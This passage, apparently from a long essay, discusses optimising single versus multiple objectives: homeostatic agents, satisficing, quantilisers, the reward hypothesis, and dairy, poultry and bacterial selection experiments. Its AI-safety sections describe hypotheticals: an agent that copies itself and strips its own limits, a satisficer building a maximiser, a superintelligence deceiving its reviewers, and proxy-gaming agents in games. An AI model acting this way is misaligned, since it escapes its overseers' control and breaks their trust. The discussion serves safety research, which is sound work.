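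The post also describes other difficulties. An agent that tried to keep food and water perfectly balanced would constantly run between the two. An agent might put all its effort into a target it cannot reach and neglect the rest, so designers need a way to give up on some targets. Squaring can also hide a problem if the designer groups the deviations badly. A shortfall of 10 for a whole group gives a penalty of 100, but recording it as a shortfall of 1 for each of ten people gives a penalty of 10. Some limits should perhaps not be traded off at all. For these, Pihlakas has suggested two tiers, in which safety objectives constrain performance objectives but the agent can still trade off safety objectives against each other. Pihlakas and Kuriakose later found with language models that even an agent with good targets may not keep to them.

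### A mild optimiser that builds a strong one

A commenter beneath the post raised a standard objection, using the example of an AI that wants exactly 100 paperclips in a bin and is also lazy, in that every thought and action is slightly unpleasant for it. It will not build a fortress around the bin to make the count a tiny bit more certain, because that is too much work. But it could rent a server, copy its own code and delete the part that makes it lazy. The copy would then work to raise the probability of 100 paperclips from 99.99% to 99.9999% and beyond. The commenter doubts that further objectives would help, because an agent that also wants lunch can eat while its copy builds the fortress.

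Pihlakas agreed that this could happen, but replied that homeostasis was meant as only one of several properties a safe agent needs. Pihlakas also disputed the assumption that making the copy has no downside for the original agent, arguing that the original would be accountable for whatever the copy did. A properly built copy would also have the same range of targets, so it would notice when the fortress began to harm something else. Pihlakas added that building more and more walls would use more resources than the extra protection justified, and that somebody who orders 100 paperclips probably means to take them away, so the number in the bin doesn't need to stay at 100 forever.

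The reply works against an agent whose only goal is paperclips. It is weaker against the general objection because it depends on the agent's targets covering the harm a strong copy would do. If nobody listed the river that the fortress blocks, neither the agent nor its copy has a reason to leave the river alone. In the school, slack protected the unlisted music, but a tireless copy would use up that slack. Another commenter on the post makes a more defensible claim, supporting the design for agents of roughly human intelligence and speed that cannot make many copies of themselves.

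### Satisficing

Simon argued for satisficing because people have limited information and ability to calculate. His case can hold even when only results matter, since simple heuristics sometimes outperform elaborate optimal models, as *On Robustness* notes. More recent writers recommend satisficing for safety. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) includes replacing optimisation with satisficing among the ideas from post-growth economics that could reduce the risks of AI. The SatisfIA project, described in *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs*, is developing agents that fulfil goals expressed as constraints and do not maximise anything.

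*When robustly tolerable beats precariously optimal*, the title of an essay by the philosopher Amanda Askell, summarises the appeal of such proposals. Suppose a tolerable plan is worth 6 whatever happens, while a precarious plan is worth 10 if the forecast is right and −90 if it is wrong. The precarious plan has the higher expected value only if the chance of a wrong forecast is below 4%. Above 4%, a maximiser who knew these numbers would also choose the tolerable plan. The case for settling for less is therefore strongest when nobody knows how likely failure is or how bad it would be.

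A threshold alone does not make an agent prefer a tolerable plan over a harmful one. *New paper* (2015), a research announcement from the AI safety organisation MIRI (Machine Intelligence Research Institute), uses the example of an AI that trades shares with the sole objective of making money, even if it crashes the market. Suppose a satisficing version of this AI has to make at least $1 million. An ordinary portfolio that makes $1.1 million is acceptable, but so is a scheme that makes $500 million by causing a crash. If the AI considers familiar plans first, it will probably stop at the portfolio, but that safety comes from the search order. Raising the threshold beyond what ordinary plans can achieve would leave only strange ones. MIRI also mentions the objection that a satisficer might build a maximiser, since maximising is a very effective way to reach a threshold.

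A satisficer needs a further rule for choosing among acceptable options, and that rule can aim at robustness. Info-gap decision theory recommends the option that stays acceptable under the largest error in the forecast. The town in the earlier example expects 1% of its disasters to be fires and puts 9% of its budget into fire protection. If it can accept an expected loss of 1.5, this plan stays acceptable until fires make up 4.1% of disasters. A plan that spends 21% of the budget on fire protection stays acceptable up to 6.7%, and no other split does better. The town would get the same split by minimising its worst-case loss for fire probabilities up to 6.7%.

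### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed a different rule for using the slack. A quantiliser starts from a distribution of actions, γ, which might describe how likely a person is to take each one. It ranks the actions by the proxy and picks at random from the top fraction *q*, keeping their relative probabilities under γ. A 0.1-quantiliser picks from the top 10%. At *q* = 1 it imitates γ, and as *q* approaches zero it becomes a maximiser restricted to actions that γ includes.

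Because a quantiliser chooses from a fraction *q* of γ, no action can become more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was under γ. For any cost *c*(*a*) that is never negative, it follows that

expected cost under the quantiliser ≤ (1/*q*) × expected cost under γ

Suppose γ contains 1,000 equally likely plans, and one of them would do $1 billion of damage. Choosing at random from γ has an expected cost of $1 million. A maximiser that ranks the harmful plan first will choose it every time, at a cost of $1 billion. A 0.1-quantiliser picks at random from the best 100 plans, so its expected cost is at most $10 million. A 0.01-quantiliser picks from the best 10, which raises the limit to $100 million. The designers do not have to know which plan is harmful or why, so the bound holds even for harm to objectives that nobody listed. However, the protection depends on how common harmful plans are in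 γ. If 100 of the 1,000 plans were this harmful and all of them ranked in the top tenth, a 0.1-quantiliser would do as much damage as the maximiser.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines when the guarantee holds. Carey writes the true value of an action as U + I, where U is the proxy and I is everything the proxy leaves out. The guarantee assumes that the people demonstrating the task do tolerably well on I, so that its average under γ is at least −*k*. If I is never positive, the quantiliser's true performance is at least its average proxy score minus *k*/*q*, and no other strategy has a better guarantee. The proof needs some upper limit on I. Otherwise, a plan with an unmeasured benefit of $1 billion could offset another with an unmeasured cost of $1 billion. The average of I under γ would look harmless, but the quantiliser might leave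 out the good plan and keep the bad one.

If the hidden part has a lower limit but no upper limit, Carey shows that either imitating people or maximising the proxy has a better guarantee than quantilising. If it has no limit in either direction, only imitation has any guarantee. Carey also finds that an agent that maximises a weighted sum of imitation and reward can do arbitrarily badly because, unlike with a quantiliser, a high enough proxy score can outweigh any departure from what people do.

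Carey then tried quantilisers in three simulated games, training them on recordings of human play. In the first, a car had to get over a hill quickly, but the proxy rewarded being far to the right. In the second, a one-legged robot had to hop forward, but the proxy rewarded leaning forward. In the third, a pinball game, the proxy was the score, and the designer objected to a trick that trapped the ball between two bumpers. Agents that maximised the proxy exploited it in all three games. The car stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing, and the robot leaned until it fell over. Quantilisers did better than these agents in all three, but they clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping game, with *q* at 0.01. In the other two they did somewhat worse than imitation, even though pinball was the only game where the guarantee applied.

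The bound also weakens quickly when an agent makes many decisions. A quantiliser that picks from the top tenth at each of ten steps can make a particular sequence of actions ten billion times as likely as under γ. MIRI reports that Taylor found ordinary quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilisation to sequences of decisions and proves that computing the resulting policy is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation.

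Quantilisers partly answer the objection about building a stronger optimiser. A quantiliser will rarely delegate its task to a maximiser if such delegation is very unlikely under γ. When Taylor proposed this, hardly anybody handed work to an AI agent. Many people now do so every day, so delegation would no longer be very unlikely under a γ copied from their behaviour.

### Can a single reward express everything people want?

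Some of the rules above reduce everything to one number and others do not, and Silver and colleagues disagree with Vamplew and colleagues about which approach is more general. *Reward is enough*, by Silver and colleagues, holds that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. It treats learning with several objectives as a special case that a general reward maximiser could handle anyway. Vamplew and colleagues argue that a single reward is the special case, because it is a list of rewards with only one entry, and that the method that handles lists is the general one.

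Vamplew and colleagues also object that some preferences have no equivalent in a single number. One is a lexicographic ordering, which compares options on the most important objective and uses the next only to break ties. No single score can reproduce such an ordering when the first objective is continuous, though it is easy to construct one when the objectives have only a few levels. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) describes search agents whose reward is the accuracy of the answer plus a quarter of a retrieval score, both measured from 0 to 1. A fully right answer therefore always outranks a fully wrong one, but between those extremes accuracy and retrieval still trade off. An answer with an accuracy of 0.6 and perfect retrieval earns 0.85, more than an answer with an accuracy of 0.8 and no retrieval credit.

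The computer scientist Richard Sutton had earlier proposed the reward hypothesis, which is that all goals amount to maximising the expected total of a single reward. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when this is true. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between gambles, where the possible outcomes are histories, meaning sequences of everything the agent observes and does. A reward that depends only on the latest step can express the goal if and only if the preferences meet five conditions:

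- Completeness: for any two gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Independence: someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin toss for an apple or chocolate to a coin toss for a banana or chocolate.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
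- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step *t* at the start of two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a factor γ(*t*) between 0 and 1, which depends only on that step. (This γ is a discount factor and has nothing to do with the quantiliser's distribution.)

When all five hold, the value *u* of a history that begins with step *t* and continues with *h* is *r*(*t*) + γ(*t*)*u*(*h*), where *r* is the reward.

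Constraints can break these conditions. Suppose a taxi company wants the highest average profit that keeps its average safety score at or above 0. Policy A has a profit of 4 and a safety score of 0, and policy B has a profit of 10 and a safety score of −2. The company prefers A, since B is not allowed. Now mix each policy half and half with a cautious policy C, which has a profit of 0 and a safety score of 2. The mixture with A averages a profit of 2 and a safety score of 1. The mixture with B averages 5 and 0, so the company now prefers it, because it is allowed and more profitable. This reversal violates independence, and no single reward can produce both choices. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example, and another in which a constraint violates continuity. The view that no amount of help makes up for a privacy violation also breaks continuity, if it rules out even the smallest risk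 of a violation.

Attitudes to risk can conflict with the fifth condition. In another case that Bowling and colleagues discuss, an agent first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses whether to receive 0 or 1. If it dislikes variation strongly enough, it should choose the opposite of what it got, so that the total is always 1. To do this it has to remember the first result, and a reward that depends only on the latest step cannot train it to do this. The designer can solve the problem by making the reward depend on the earlier result as well. Any preferences that meet the first four conditions can be expressed as a single-number reward if the reward may depend on the whole history.

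These results concern whether a suitable reward exists. They do not show that anybody could write it down, that training would produce an agent that pursues it, or that the agent would be robust. The head teacher who cares only about maths can meet all five conditions and still get rid of music. The taxi company violates independence, but it could still have set its safety threshold far too low. A single reward can also lead an agent to choose the balanced option. If a designer waits for each result and then uses the smaller of its two scores as the reward, the agent that maximises this reward will choose (5, 5). Kloumann and Tygert point out that any behaviour maximises a function that equals 1 for what actually happens and 0 for everything else, though nobody could use such a function to design anything.

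Vamplew and colleagues have practical reasons for keeping scores separate that bear on robustness. An agent that receives a list of rewards can learn good policies for many trade-offs at once. If people later decide that the trade-off was wrong, they can switch to another policy without retraining, and after an accident they can check which trade-off led to it. This protects against one kind of error in the objective, a wrong set of weights, but only if somebody notices the error. If reviewers find that an objective was missing, the designers may have to change the system itself. Vamplew and colleagues also acknowledge that a superintelligent system might deceive the people reviewing it.

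## Livestock breeding: selection for one trait and for many

Animal breeders have run something close to an experiment on single-objective selection. For much of the twentieth century, they selected cattle and poultry mainly for yield, recorded the results and, in a few places, kept unselected animals for comparison. They later added some of the neglected traits to the objective, so researchers can see what that changed.

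### Heritability and correlated response

A breeder who keeps the heaviest chickens is choosing partly for good genes and partly for good luck, such as a warm spot in the barn. Heritability, written *h*², is the share of the variation in a trait that comes from genetic differences parents can pass on. If the heritability of body weight is 0.30 and the chosen parents are 100 g heavier than the flock average, their chicks will grow up about 30 g heavier than average.

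Selection on one trait changes another if the two have a genetic correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. A negative genetic correlation between milk yield and fertility means that genes that raise yield tend to go with lower fertility. This happens because some genes affect both traits, and because genes for different traits can sit close together on a chromosome, so a calf usually inherits them together.

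If a breeder selects on trait X alone, the correlated response in trait Y after one generation is

*i* × *h_X* × *h_Y* × *r* × *σ_Y*

Here *i* is the selection intensity, the number of standard deviations by which the chosen parents exceed the average on X. The genetic correlation is *r*, *h_X* and *h_Y* are the square roots of the two heritabilities, and *σ_Y* is the standard deviation of the animals' measured values of Y. The parents' genetic advantage on X is *i* × *h_X*. Multiplying it by *r* gives the expected genetic advantage or disadvantage on Y, and multiplying by *h_Y* × *σ_Y* converts the result into the units of Y.

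Suppose X has a heritability of 0.30, Y has a heritability of 0.04, their genetic correlation is −0.3, and the selection intensity is 1, roughly what a breeder achieves by keeping the best 38% of animals. Selecting for X raises it by 0.30 standard deviations per generation and changes Y by 1 × 0.55 × 0.2 × −0.3, a fall of about 0.033 standard deviations. After ten generations at the same rates, X has risen by three standard deviations and Y has fallen by a third of one.

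These numbers are realistic for dairy cows. *Breeding Dairy Cattle for Female Fertility and Production* (2022) gives a heritability of 0.04 for daughter pregnancy rate, the percentage of non-pregnant cows that become pregnant in each 21-day period. It lists genetic correlations between protein yield and measures of fertility that range from about −0.15 to −0.37.

A loss of 0.033 is slow to repair, because a breeder who switched to selecting for fertility alone, at the same intensity, would gain only 0.04 standard deviations per generation. Selecting for both traits is less drastic. If the breeder ranks animals by X plus 0.82 times Y, with both in standard deviations, Y stays level and X rises by 0.21 per generation instead of 0.30 (assuming that the measured traits are uncorrelated). Most of that reduction is due to poor information about the animals' genetic merit. A breeder who knew every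 animal's exact merit could hold Y level and give up only about 5% of the progress in X.

### The Minnesota Holsteins

Since 1964 the University of Minnesota has kept a line of Holstein cattle without genetic selection. It kept a second line under the same management and selected it for high milk yield. *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle* (Ma, Sonstegard et al., 2019) reports that milk yield and daughter pregnancy rate stayed flat in the unselected line, while the selected line followed the national trend. Between 1964 and 2004, the average American Holstein's yield rose by 79%, from 6,309 to 11,324 kg a year, and cows came to take about 30 days longer to conceive.

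The lines shared their surroundings, so a change in feeding or housing is unlikely to explain why only one became less fertile. Nobody was selecting for low fertility, and the United States had no national genetic evaluation for daughter pregnancy rate until 2003. Ma and colleagues conclude that the decline was a correlated response to selection for milk.

They then compared the DNA of 317 animals representing the unselected population with that of 215 bulls born after about 20 years of selection and 1,654 cows after 40 years, at some 46,000 marker positions. At about 40% of the positions, the frequency of a genetic variant differed by at least ten percentage points between the unselected animals and the modern cows. Minnesota's modern cows almost never differed that much from modern Holsteins elsewhere. Change was much more widespread in the first 20 years than in the next 20. Ma and colleagues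 link the slowdown to the traits that joined the national evaluation after 1985, which spread selection over more parts of the genome. They found no variant that selection had driven to a frequency of 100%, so breeders still had the variation they would need to select in the opposite direction.

Ma and colleagues identified 234 regions with signs of selection, of which 125 contained or lay near 198 genes known to affect fertility. The regions also included 67 immunity genes. The markers' estimated effects on milk yield and on pregnancy rate had a correlation of −0.27 across the whole genome, −0.30 in the selected regions with known fertility genes, and −0.21 in the other selected regions. They infer from this that some variants harmful to fertility spread because they sat near variants that raised milk yield, a process called hitchhiking.

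The evidence for hitchhiking is weaker than the evidence for the correlated response. The selected regions as a whole had the same correlation as the whole genome, −0.27. The calculation also leaves out the region around the gene *DGAT1*, which has an extremely large effect on milk. With that region included, the correlation in the regions with fertility genes is −0.17, weaker than the genome's −0.26. The count of 198 fertility genes is also hard to interpret without an estimate of how many would be found near 234 randomly chosen regions.

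The study also had only one line of each kind, both at one university, so some of the difference between them could be due to chance. However, Ma and colleagues judge that chance changes in the unselected line were insignificant, and the selected line's match with the national trend makes chance a less likely explanation. The DNA comparison included bulls from the 1950s and many cows from other herds, so it did not compare the two lines alone. The case for weaker immunity is mostly conjecture. Selected Holsteins had higher veterinary bills, and Ma and colleagues hypothesise that declining immunity was the reason.

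One group of 160 cows in their data, all daughters of the same bull, was an exception. These cows combined high milk yield with a high pregnancy rate, few of the milk cells that indicate udder infection, and fewer calving problems than the other modern cows. A genetic correlation of −0.3 is weak enough for many such animals to exist, and a breeder who selects for both traits can find them.

### From two traits to an index of profit

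American dairy evaluations covered two traits in 1926, milk and fat yield. By 2018 the national index, called Net Merit, combined 36. USDA, the US Department of Agriculture, sets out the revision that took effect in April 2025 in *Net merit as a measure of lifetime profit*. It has 12 individual traits and five composites, such as one for six diseases. The table shows how the emphasis has shifted since USDA's first economic index in 1971, in per cent of the total:

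| Year | Milk, fat and protein | Length of productive life | Pregnancy and conception rates | Other traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1994 | 74 | 20 | 0 | 6 |
| 2003 | 55 | 11 | 7 | 27 |
| 2010 | 35 | 22 | 11 | 32 |
| 2025 | 39 | 12 | 6 | 43 |

Fertility was added to the index in August 2003. In *Changes to Evaluation System*, VanRaden, Seykora and colleagues (2003) announced that daughter pregnancy rate would receive 7% of the emphasis and ease of calving another 4%, mostly by reducing the emphasis on milk volume and productive life. The ranking of bulls changed little, with a correlation of 0.98 between the new and old scores of recently tested bulls.

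One version of the gene *DGAT1* raises fat yield but lowers milk and protein yield. In the 20 years after 1964, when selection gave fat a lot of weight and protein little, the frequency of that version rose from 7% to 29%. It has changed little since the mid-1980s, which Ma and colleagues attribute to selection for milk and protein offsetting selection for fat.

Net Merit includes many traits, but breeders still rank animals by one number, expected lifetime profit compared with that of cows born in 2020. USDA calculates it as a weighted sum, with a dollar value for each trait. In the 2025 version, an extra pound of fat is worth $5.01, an extra month of productive life $30 and an extra percentage point of daughter pregnancy rate $6. A bull whose daughters are one point worse on pregnancy rate can make up for it with 1.2 extra pounds of fat. The $6 understates what fertility is worth to a farmer,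 since cows that conceive easily also tend to stay in the herd longer, and the index counts that under productive life. Still, the dollar values come from market prices. Fat gained weight in 2025 and protein lost it because butterfat had become more expensive.

USDA acknowledges that animal welfare may be a goal of society but gives it no monetary value in the index. The index may have dozens of traits, but it counts a painful condition only as far as the condition costs the farmer money, and leaves out the animal's suffering itself.

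A positive weight doesn't guarantee that a trait will improve, either. USDA expects a decade of selection on the 2025 index to add about 1,540 pounds to a cow's genetic merit for milk, almost eight months to her productive life and about two percentage points to her conception rate. It also expects daughter pregnancy rate to fall by 0.2 points and the score for feet and legs to decline slightly, although both have positive weights, because those weights are too small to overcome the correlated responses to selection on the other traits. The loss in pregnancy rate is negligible. One point corresponds to about four days, so the expected delay is less than a day per decade, compared with seven or eight days per decade between 1964 and 2004.

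### How far fertility recovered

The index changed, and so did the way breeders predict an animal's merit. The first official genomic evaluations of American dairy cattle appeared in January 2009, according to *Genomic selection in United States dairy cattle* (2022). In genomic selection, breeders read tens of thousands of markers in a young animal's DNA and predict its merit from the records of other animals that carry the same variants, so they no longer have to wait years for a bull's daughters to grow up and produce milk.

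García-Ruiz, Cole and colleagues (2016), in *Changes in genetic selection differentials and generation intervals*, measured the effect of genomic selection in US Holsteins. Genetic trends in fertility, lifespan and udder health went from close to zero to strongly favourable. Progress in yield also sped up, with annual genetic gains rising by 50–100%, while gains for traits with low heritability became three to four times as large. This is what one would expect if poor information had been the main obstacle. When heritability is 0.04, a cow's own record is a very poor guide to her genes, and pooling records from thousands of other cows, related and unrelated, helps a great deal.

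The long genetic decline had more or less stopped before genomic selection began, most likely because the index had rewarded productive life since 1994 and fertility since 2003. Genomic selection then sped up whatever breeders were selecting for. If breeders had still been using the 1971 index, which included only milk and fat, genomic selection would presumably have made fertility fall faster. How much the index and genomic selection each contributed cannot be determined from the dates, because USDA kept changing the weights after 2009 and nobody kept a national herd on the old index for comparison.

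Herd management, including hormone treatment, can also raise fertility without any change in the genes. Consentini, Wiltbank and Sartori (2021), in *Factors That Optimize Reproductive Efficiency in Dairy Herds*, credit selection and genomics with great progress in cows' genetic potential for reproduction, but also report that many farms have had great success with timed insemination, in which hormones make cows ovulate on schedule so that staff don't have to watch for signs that a cow is ready. In a trial with 2,979 cows on six farms, one hormone injection five days after insemination increased the share that became pregnant from 37.3% to 40.8%.

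Management also affects the measurements that breeders use. If a farmer waits longer to inseminate a particular cow, her pregnancy rate looks worse even though her fertility is the same. USDA therefore shifted a little of the value of daughter pregnancy rate to conception rate. *Targeted use of automated estrus detection and strategies to improve fertility outcomes* (2026) adds that a cow can score well because she ovulates sooner after calving, because she needs fewer inseminations, or because she shows strong sexual behaviour in a herd where staff watch for it. That last advantage would matter less on a farm that inseminates on a fixed schedule.

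Fertility has only partly recovered. *Genome-wide association and genomic prediction for a reproductive index summarizing fertility outcomes* (2023) still calls poor fertility a persistent problem in American Holsteins, and USDA assumed in its 2025 calculations that only 42% of inseminations of cows succeed. Faster selection has also increased inbreeding. *Inbreeding and runs of homozygosity before and after genomic selection* reports that average inbreeding among genotyped North American Holsteins rose from 0.12 in 2011 to 0.15 in 2016. This figure is roughly the share of an animal's genome where it inherited the same stretch of DNA from both parents. USDA leaves inbreeding to the software farmers use to plan matings, which is separate from the index.

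### Selecting cages of hens

Breeders can also change an outcome by changing whom they compare. When hens share a cage, the number of eggs a hen lays depends partly on her neighbours, who may peck her, injure her or even kill her. Ellen, Rodenburg and colleagues (2014), in *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*, therefore split a hen's genetic merit into a direct effect on herself, *A_D*, and a social effect on each of her cage mates, *A_S*. In a cage of *n* hens, her total effect is

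*A_D* + (*n* − 1) × *A_S*

Suppose a hen's genes make her lay ten extra eggs, but her aggression makes each of her 11 cage mates lay two fewer. Her total effect is 10 − 22, a loss of 12 eggs. A breeder who tests hens in separate cages will see only the ten extra eggs and keep her. If the breeder instead fills a cage with 12 hens that all have her genes, each will lay 12 fewer eggs than average, and the breeder will reject them all.

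Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, tried the second method on a line of White Leghorns. He housed each family together in one cage and kept or rejected each cage as a whole. Annual mortality in the shared cages fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth. Muir, Cheng and Croney (2014), in *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding*, add that egg production per hen housed rose from 91 to 237. Because dead hens lay no eggs, much of this gain must have come from better survival. By the end, hens in shared cages died no more often than hens that lived alone.

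Another test compared the group-selected hens with unselected hens from the same original stock and with a newer sample of the commercial line, which breeders had selected for productivity in single-bird cages for another 20 years. In single cages, the commercial hens produced the most eggs, followed by the group-selected hens and then the unselected ones. In cages of 12, the group-selected hens did best. By 58 weeks of age, 20% of them had died, compared with 54% of the unselected hens and 89% of the commercial hens. The test used neither beak trimming nor dim lighting, which egg farms use to limit pecking, so losses on a real farm would have been lower.

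Mortality in the commercial line fully qualifies as fragility because selection had improved these hens in the environment where breeders tested them but made them worse than unselected birds in another. Muir and colleagues also found that, in shared cages, the group-selected hens survived heat better than both other lines, although the breeders hadn't selected for heat tolerance.

The most obvious difference between the methods is that breeders selected whole cages of hens instead of individual hens, but the hen results don't prove that this was the only difference that mattered. In a companion paper, Craig and Muir (1996) say the group line was selected for survival as well as egg production, and its history differed from the commercial line's in other ways. In a later, better-controlled experiment, Muir and colleagues selected two lines of Japanese quail for weight at 43 days, using the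 same statistical method and 16-bird cages for both. They housed one line with half-siblings and the other with birds chosen at random. The line housed with relatives gained weight about ten times as fast as the other, whose gain was indistinguishable from zero. Mortality was 6.6% among the birds housed with relatives and 8.5% among the others.

Both quail lines were selected for the same single objective. Housing relatives together worked because a bird that harmed its neighbours lowered the weights of its own family, which shared many of its genes. Breeders can get a similar result by estimating the social effects and adding them to the score. *Interaction of direct and social genetic effects with feeding regime* describes an earlier quail experiment in which a line selected this way gained about half a gram per hatch, while a line selected only for direct effects gained nothing and had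 more deaths.

### Growth and immunity in poultry

An immune system uses energy and protein that a bird could otherwise use for growth, so selection for growth might weaken it. *Immune response from a resource allocation perspective* (Rauw, 2012) reviews the evidence. A meta-analysis of poultry experiments found that selection for faster growth had a large negative effect on immune function. When erysipelas and fowl cholera broke out among turkeys, more birds died in a line selected for growth than in an unselected line. The fast-growing turkeys also died more often when researchers infected them with fowl cholera or Newcastle disease.

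Selection for health traits also reduces production. After 20 generations, chickens selected for a strong antibody response were 20% lighter than those selected for a weak one and matured 30 days later. Dairy cattle show the trade-off in both directions. In one experiment, after four generations of selection for high or low milk yield, the rate of clinical mastitis, an udder infection, was 3.1 percentage points higher in the high-yield cows than in the low-yield cows. Cows selected for low mastitis lost about 2 kg of protein yield per generation.

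Other results are mixed. Some studies found weaker antibody responses in fast-growing broilers, but another found that broilers have a strong short-term antibody response, while laying hens have a longer-lasting one and stronger cellular defences. Farmers slaughter broilers within weeks, so the birds may have little use for the laying hens' type of immunity. In sheep, higher growth and wool production are associated with heavier worm infections in Australia and New Zealand but lighter ones in Europe. The side effects of selecting for muscle also vary. *Unintended consequences of selection for increased production on the health and welfare* (van Marle-Köster and Visser, 2021) notes that double-muscled cattle have lower fertility and more difficult births. Sheep with a gene that produces similar muscles have neither problem, although their meat is tougher.

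Whether these harms count as fragility depends on what happens when conditions get worse. Breeders study this with a reaction norm, a curve that plots an animal's performance against the quality of its environment. *Genotype by environment interaction and breeding for robustness in livestock* (Rauw and Gomez-Raya, 2015) describes a robust animal as one that combines high production with a fairly flat curve. Suppose unselected chickens gain 50 g a day in a clean barn and 45 g in a dirty one, while selected chickens gain 90 g and 60 g. The selected birds are more sensitive because they lose a third of their growth in the dirty barn, compared with a tenth for the unselected birds, but they still grow faster in both barns. Selection would leave the farmer worse off in the dirty barn only if the selected birds gained less than 45 g a day there.

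By this standard, the Holsteins' slower conception was mainly a trade-off, because it appeared under ordinary management, without any disturbance, in cows that were giving far more milk. A weaker antibody response in a laboratory test is also a trade-off until the animal is exposed to an infection. The turkeys' deaths showed fragility, since the selected birds survived disease less well than unselected birds.

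Selecting for more traits can leave an animal short of resources, which can turn trade-offs into fragility. Pig breeders selected for fast, lean growth, for efficient use of feed and for larger litters. As Rauw and Gomez-Raya describe, young sows ended up with smaller appetites and less body fat while having more and faster-growing piglets to feed. Each objective made commercial sense, but the first two reduced the energy available to a sow and the third increased what she needed. The 2025 Net Merit index gives its second-largest weight, after fat, to eating less than a cow's size and yield would predict. Cows may avoid the sows' difficulties because the index also rewards survival and a long productive life.

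## Laboratory and computer evolution experiments

The University of Minnesota had one selected line of cattle and one unselected line, so part of the difference between them could have been due to chance. Biologists who work with microbes or simulated organisms can start dozens of lines and follow them for thousands of generations. They usually set the conditions and let the individuals that multiply fastest take over, whereas a breeder picks which individuals reproduce.

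### Bacteria on a constant diet

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski founded 12 populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* from a single strain. Each lives in a flask at 37°C, where glucose is the only food the original strain could use. Every day, researchers move 1% of each population into fresh liquid, where the bacteria multiply a hundredfold over six or seven generations. The researchers freeze samples every 500 generations, so they can thaw the ancestor and compare it with its descendants. After 20,000 generations, the bacteria's fitness on glucose, measured in direct competition with the ancestor, had risen by about 70%.

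Vaughn Cooper (2000), in *Consequences of Ecological Specialization in Long-Term Evolving Populations of Escherichia coli*, tested how well the same bacteria could still use other foods. Cooper put samples from all 12 lines on plates that held a different food in each well, with a dye that changes colour as the cells respire. Sixty-four of the foods gave usable results. As a group, the lines had become worse than the ancestor at using nine of these foods by generation 2,000 and 16 by generation 10,000. The number was still 16 at generation 20,000.

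Cooper compared two explanations for the losses. One is a trade-off, which biologists call antagonistic pleiotropy, where a mutation that speeds up growth on glucose also slows growth on another food. The other is mutation accumulation. A bacterium that lives on glucose doesn't need the genes that digest other foods, so mutations can damage those genes without putting it at a disadvantage. Trade-offs should cause losses early, while adaptation is fastest, and should often cause the same losses in every line. Accumulated mutations should cause losses at a steady pace that differ from line to line. They should also do far more damage in the three mutator lines, where faults in DNA repair had raised the mutation rate about a hundredfold.

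The losses occurred early and were shared across lines, and the mutators were not significantly worse than the other lines. Cooper therefore concluded that trade-offs mattered more, and published this with Lenski the same year. In the best-documented trade-off, all 12 lines lost the ability to use the sugar ribose within 2,000 generations, through a deletion that happens unusually often and gives the bacteria a small advantage on glucose.

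Leiby and Marx (2014), in *Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation, and Not Tradeoffs, Drives Limited Evolution*, found that the plates had been misleading. On the plates, the evolved bacteria seemed to have become worse even at using glucose, although they plainly grew faster on it. One population had evolved the ability to live on citrate, and on the plates it scored no higher for citrate than populations that could not. Leiby and Marx therefore measured growth directly, in well-shaken liquid, at 20,000 and 50,000 generations. They mostly used the foods on which the plates had shown losses. The table counts each combination of a line and a food:

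| Lines | Grew faster than the ancestor | Grew more slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Normal mutation rate, 20,000 generations | 118 | 58 |
| Mutators, 20,000 generations | 47 | 41 |
| Normal mutation rate, 50,000 generations | 80 | 52 |
| Mutators, 50,000 generations | 39 | 115 |

After 20,000 generations on glucose alone, the bacteria had got better at growing on other foods more often than they had got worse. By 50,000 generations, losses outnumbered gains overall, but more than two thirds of the losses were in lines with a raised mutation rate. Lines with the normal mutation rate still had more gains than losses.

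The damage took so long to appear because harmless mutations accumulate slowly at the original mutation rate. If a population of *N* cells has *U* harmless mutations per cell per generation, it produces *NU* new mutations each generation, and each has a 1/*N* chance of eventually spreading to the whole population. The population therefore accumulates *U* permanent mutations per generation, whatever its size. The original strain has about 0.001 mutations per generation, which means at most two in the first 2,000 generations and 50 in 50,000. At 0.06, the highest rate that Leiby and Marx give for the mutators, the total over 50,000 generations is 3,000.

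Tests at a lower temperature also suggested that random mutations had damaged the mutators' proteins. Many such mutations make a protein less stable, and unstable proteins hold together better when it is cooler. Relative to the ancestor, the mutators at 50,000 generations did better at 30°C than at 37°C in 98 cases and worse in 37 cases, even though they had evolved at 37°C. In 35 of the 61 cases where a mutator had stopped growing on a food altogether, it grew again at 30°C. The other lines did not generally do better at the lower temperature.

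Leiby and Marx accept that some losses, including the loss of ribose use, were trade-offs, and that only experiments on individual mutations could show whether the others were too. In *The Origins of Specialization*, Cooper (2014) accepts that the plates were a less reliable measure of fitness than growth rates. He still attributes the early losses to trade-offs, because so few mutations could have accumulated by then, but he attributes the later decline of the mutators to mutation accumulation.

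This decline differs from omission in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, where the robot reduces a neglected attribute to free resources for the proxy. The mutators mostly lost abilities without growing any better on glucose. If so, occasional days on other foods would probably have kept those genes working with little loss of growth on glucose, whereas under a trade-off the bacteria would have lost some of their improvement on glucose.

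Even this very simple environment selected for more than one ability. The bacteria use up their glucose within hours, and some can then live on acetate, a waste product, or on the contents of dead cells. Growth on acetate improved more consistently across the lines than growth on any other alternative food. Leiby and Marx suggest that leftovers like these explain some of the gains, and that other mutations helped the bacteria in laboratory conditions generally. They had expected more gains and fewer losses on foods that *E. coli* processes much as it does glucose, but this similarity predicted almost nothing.

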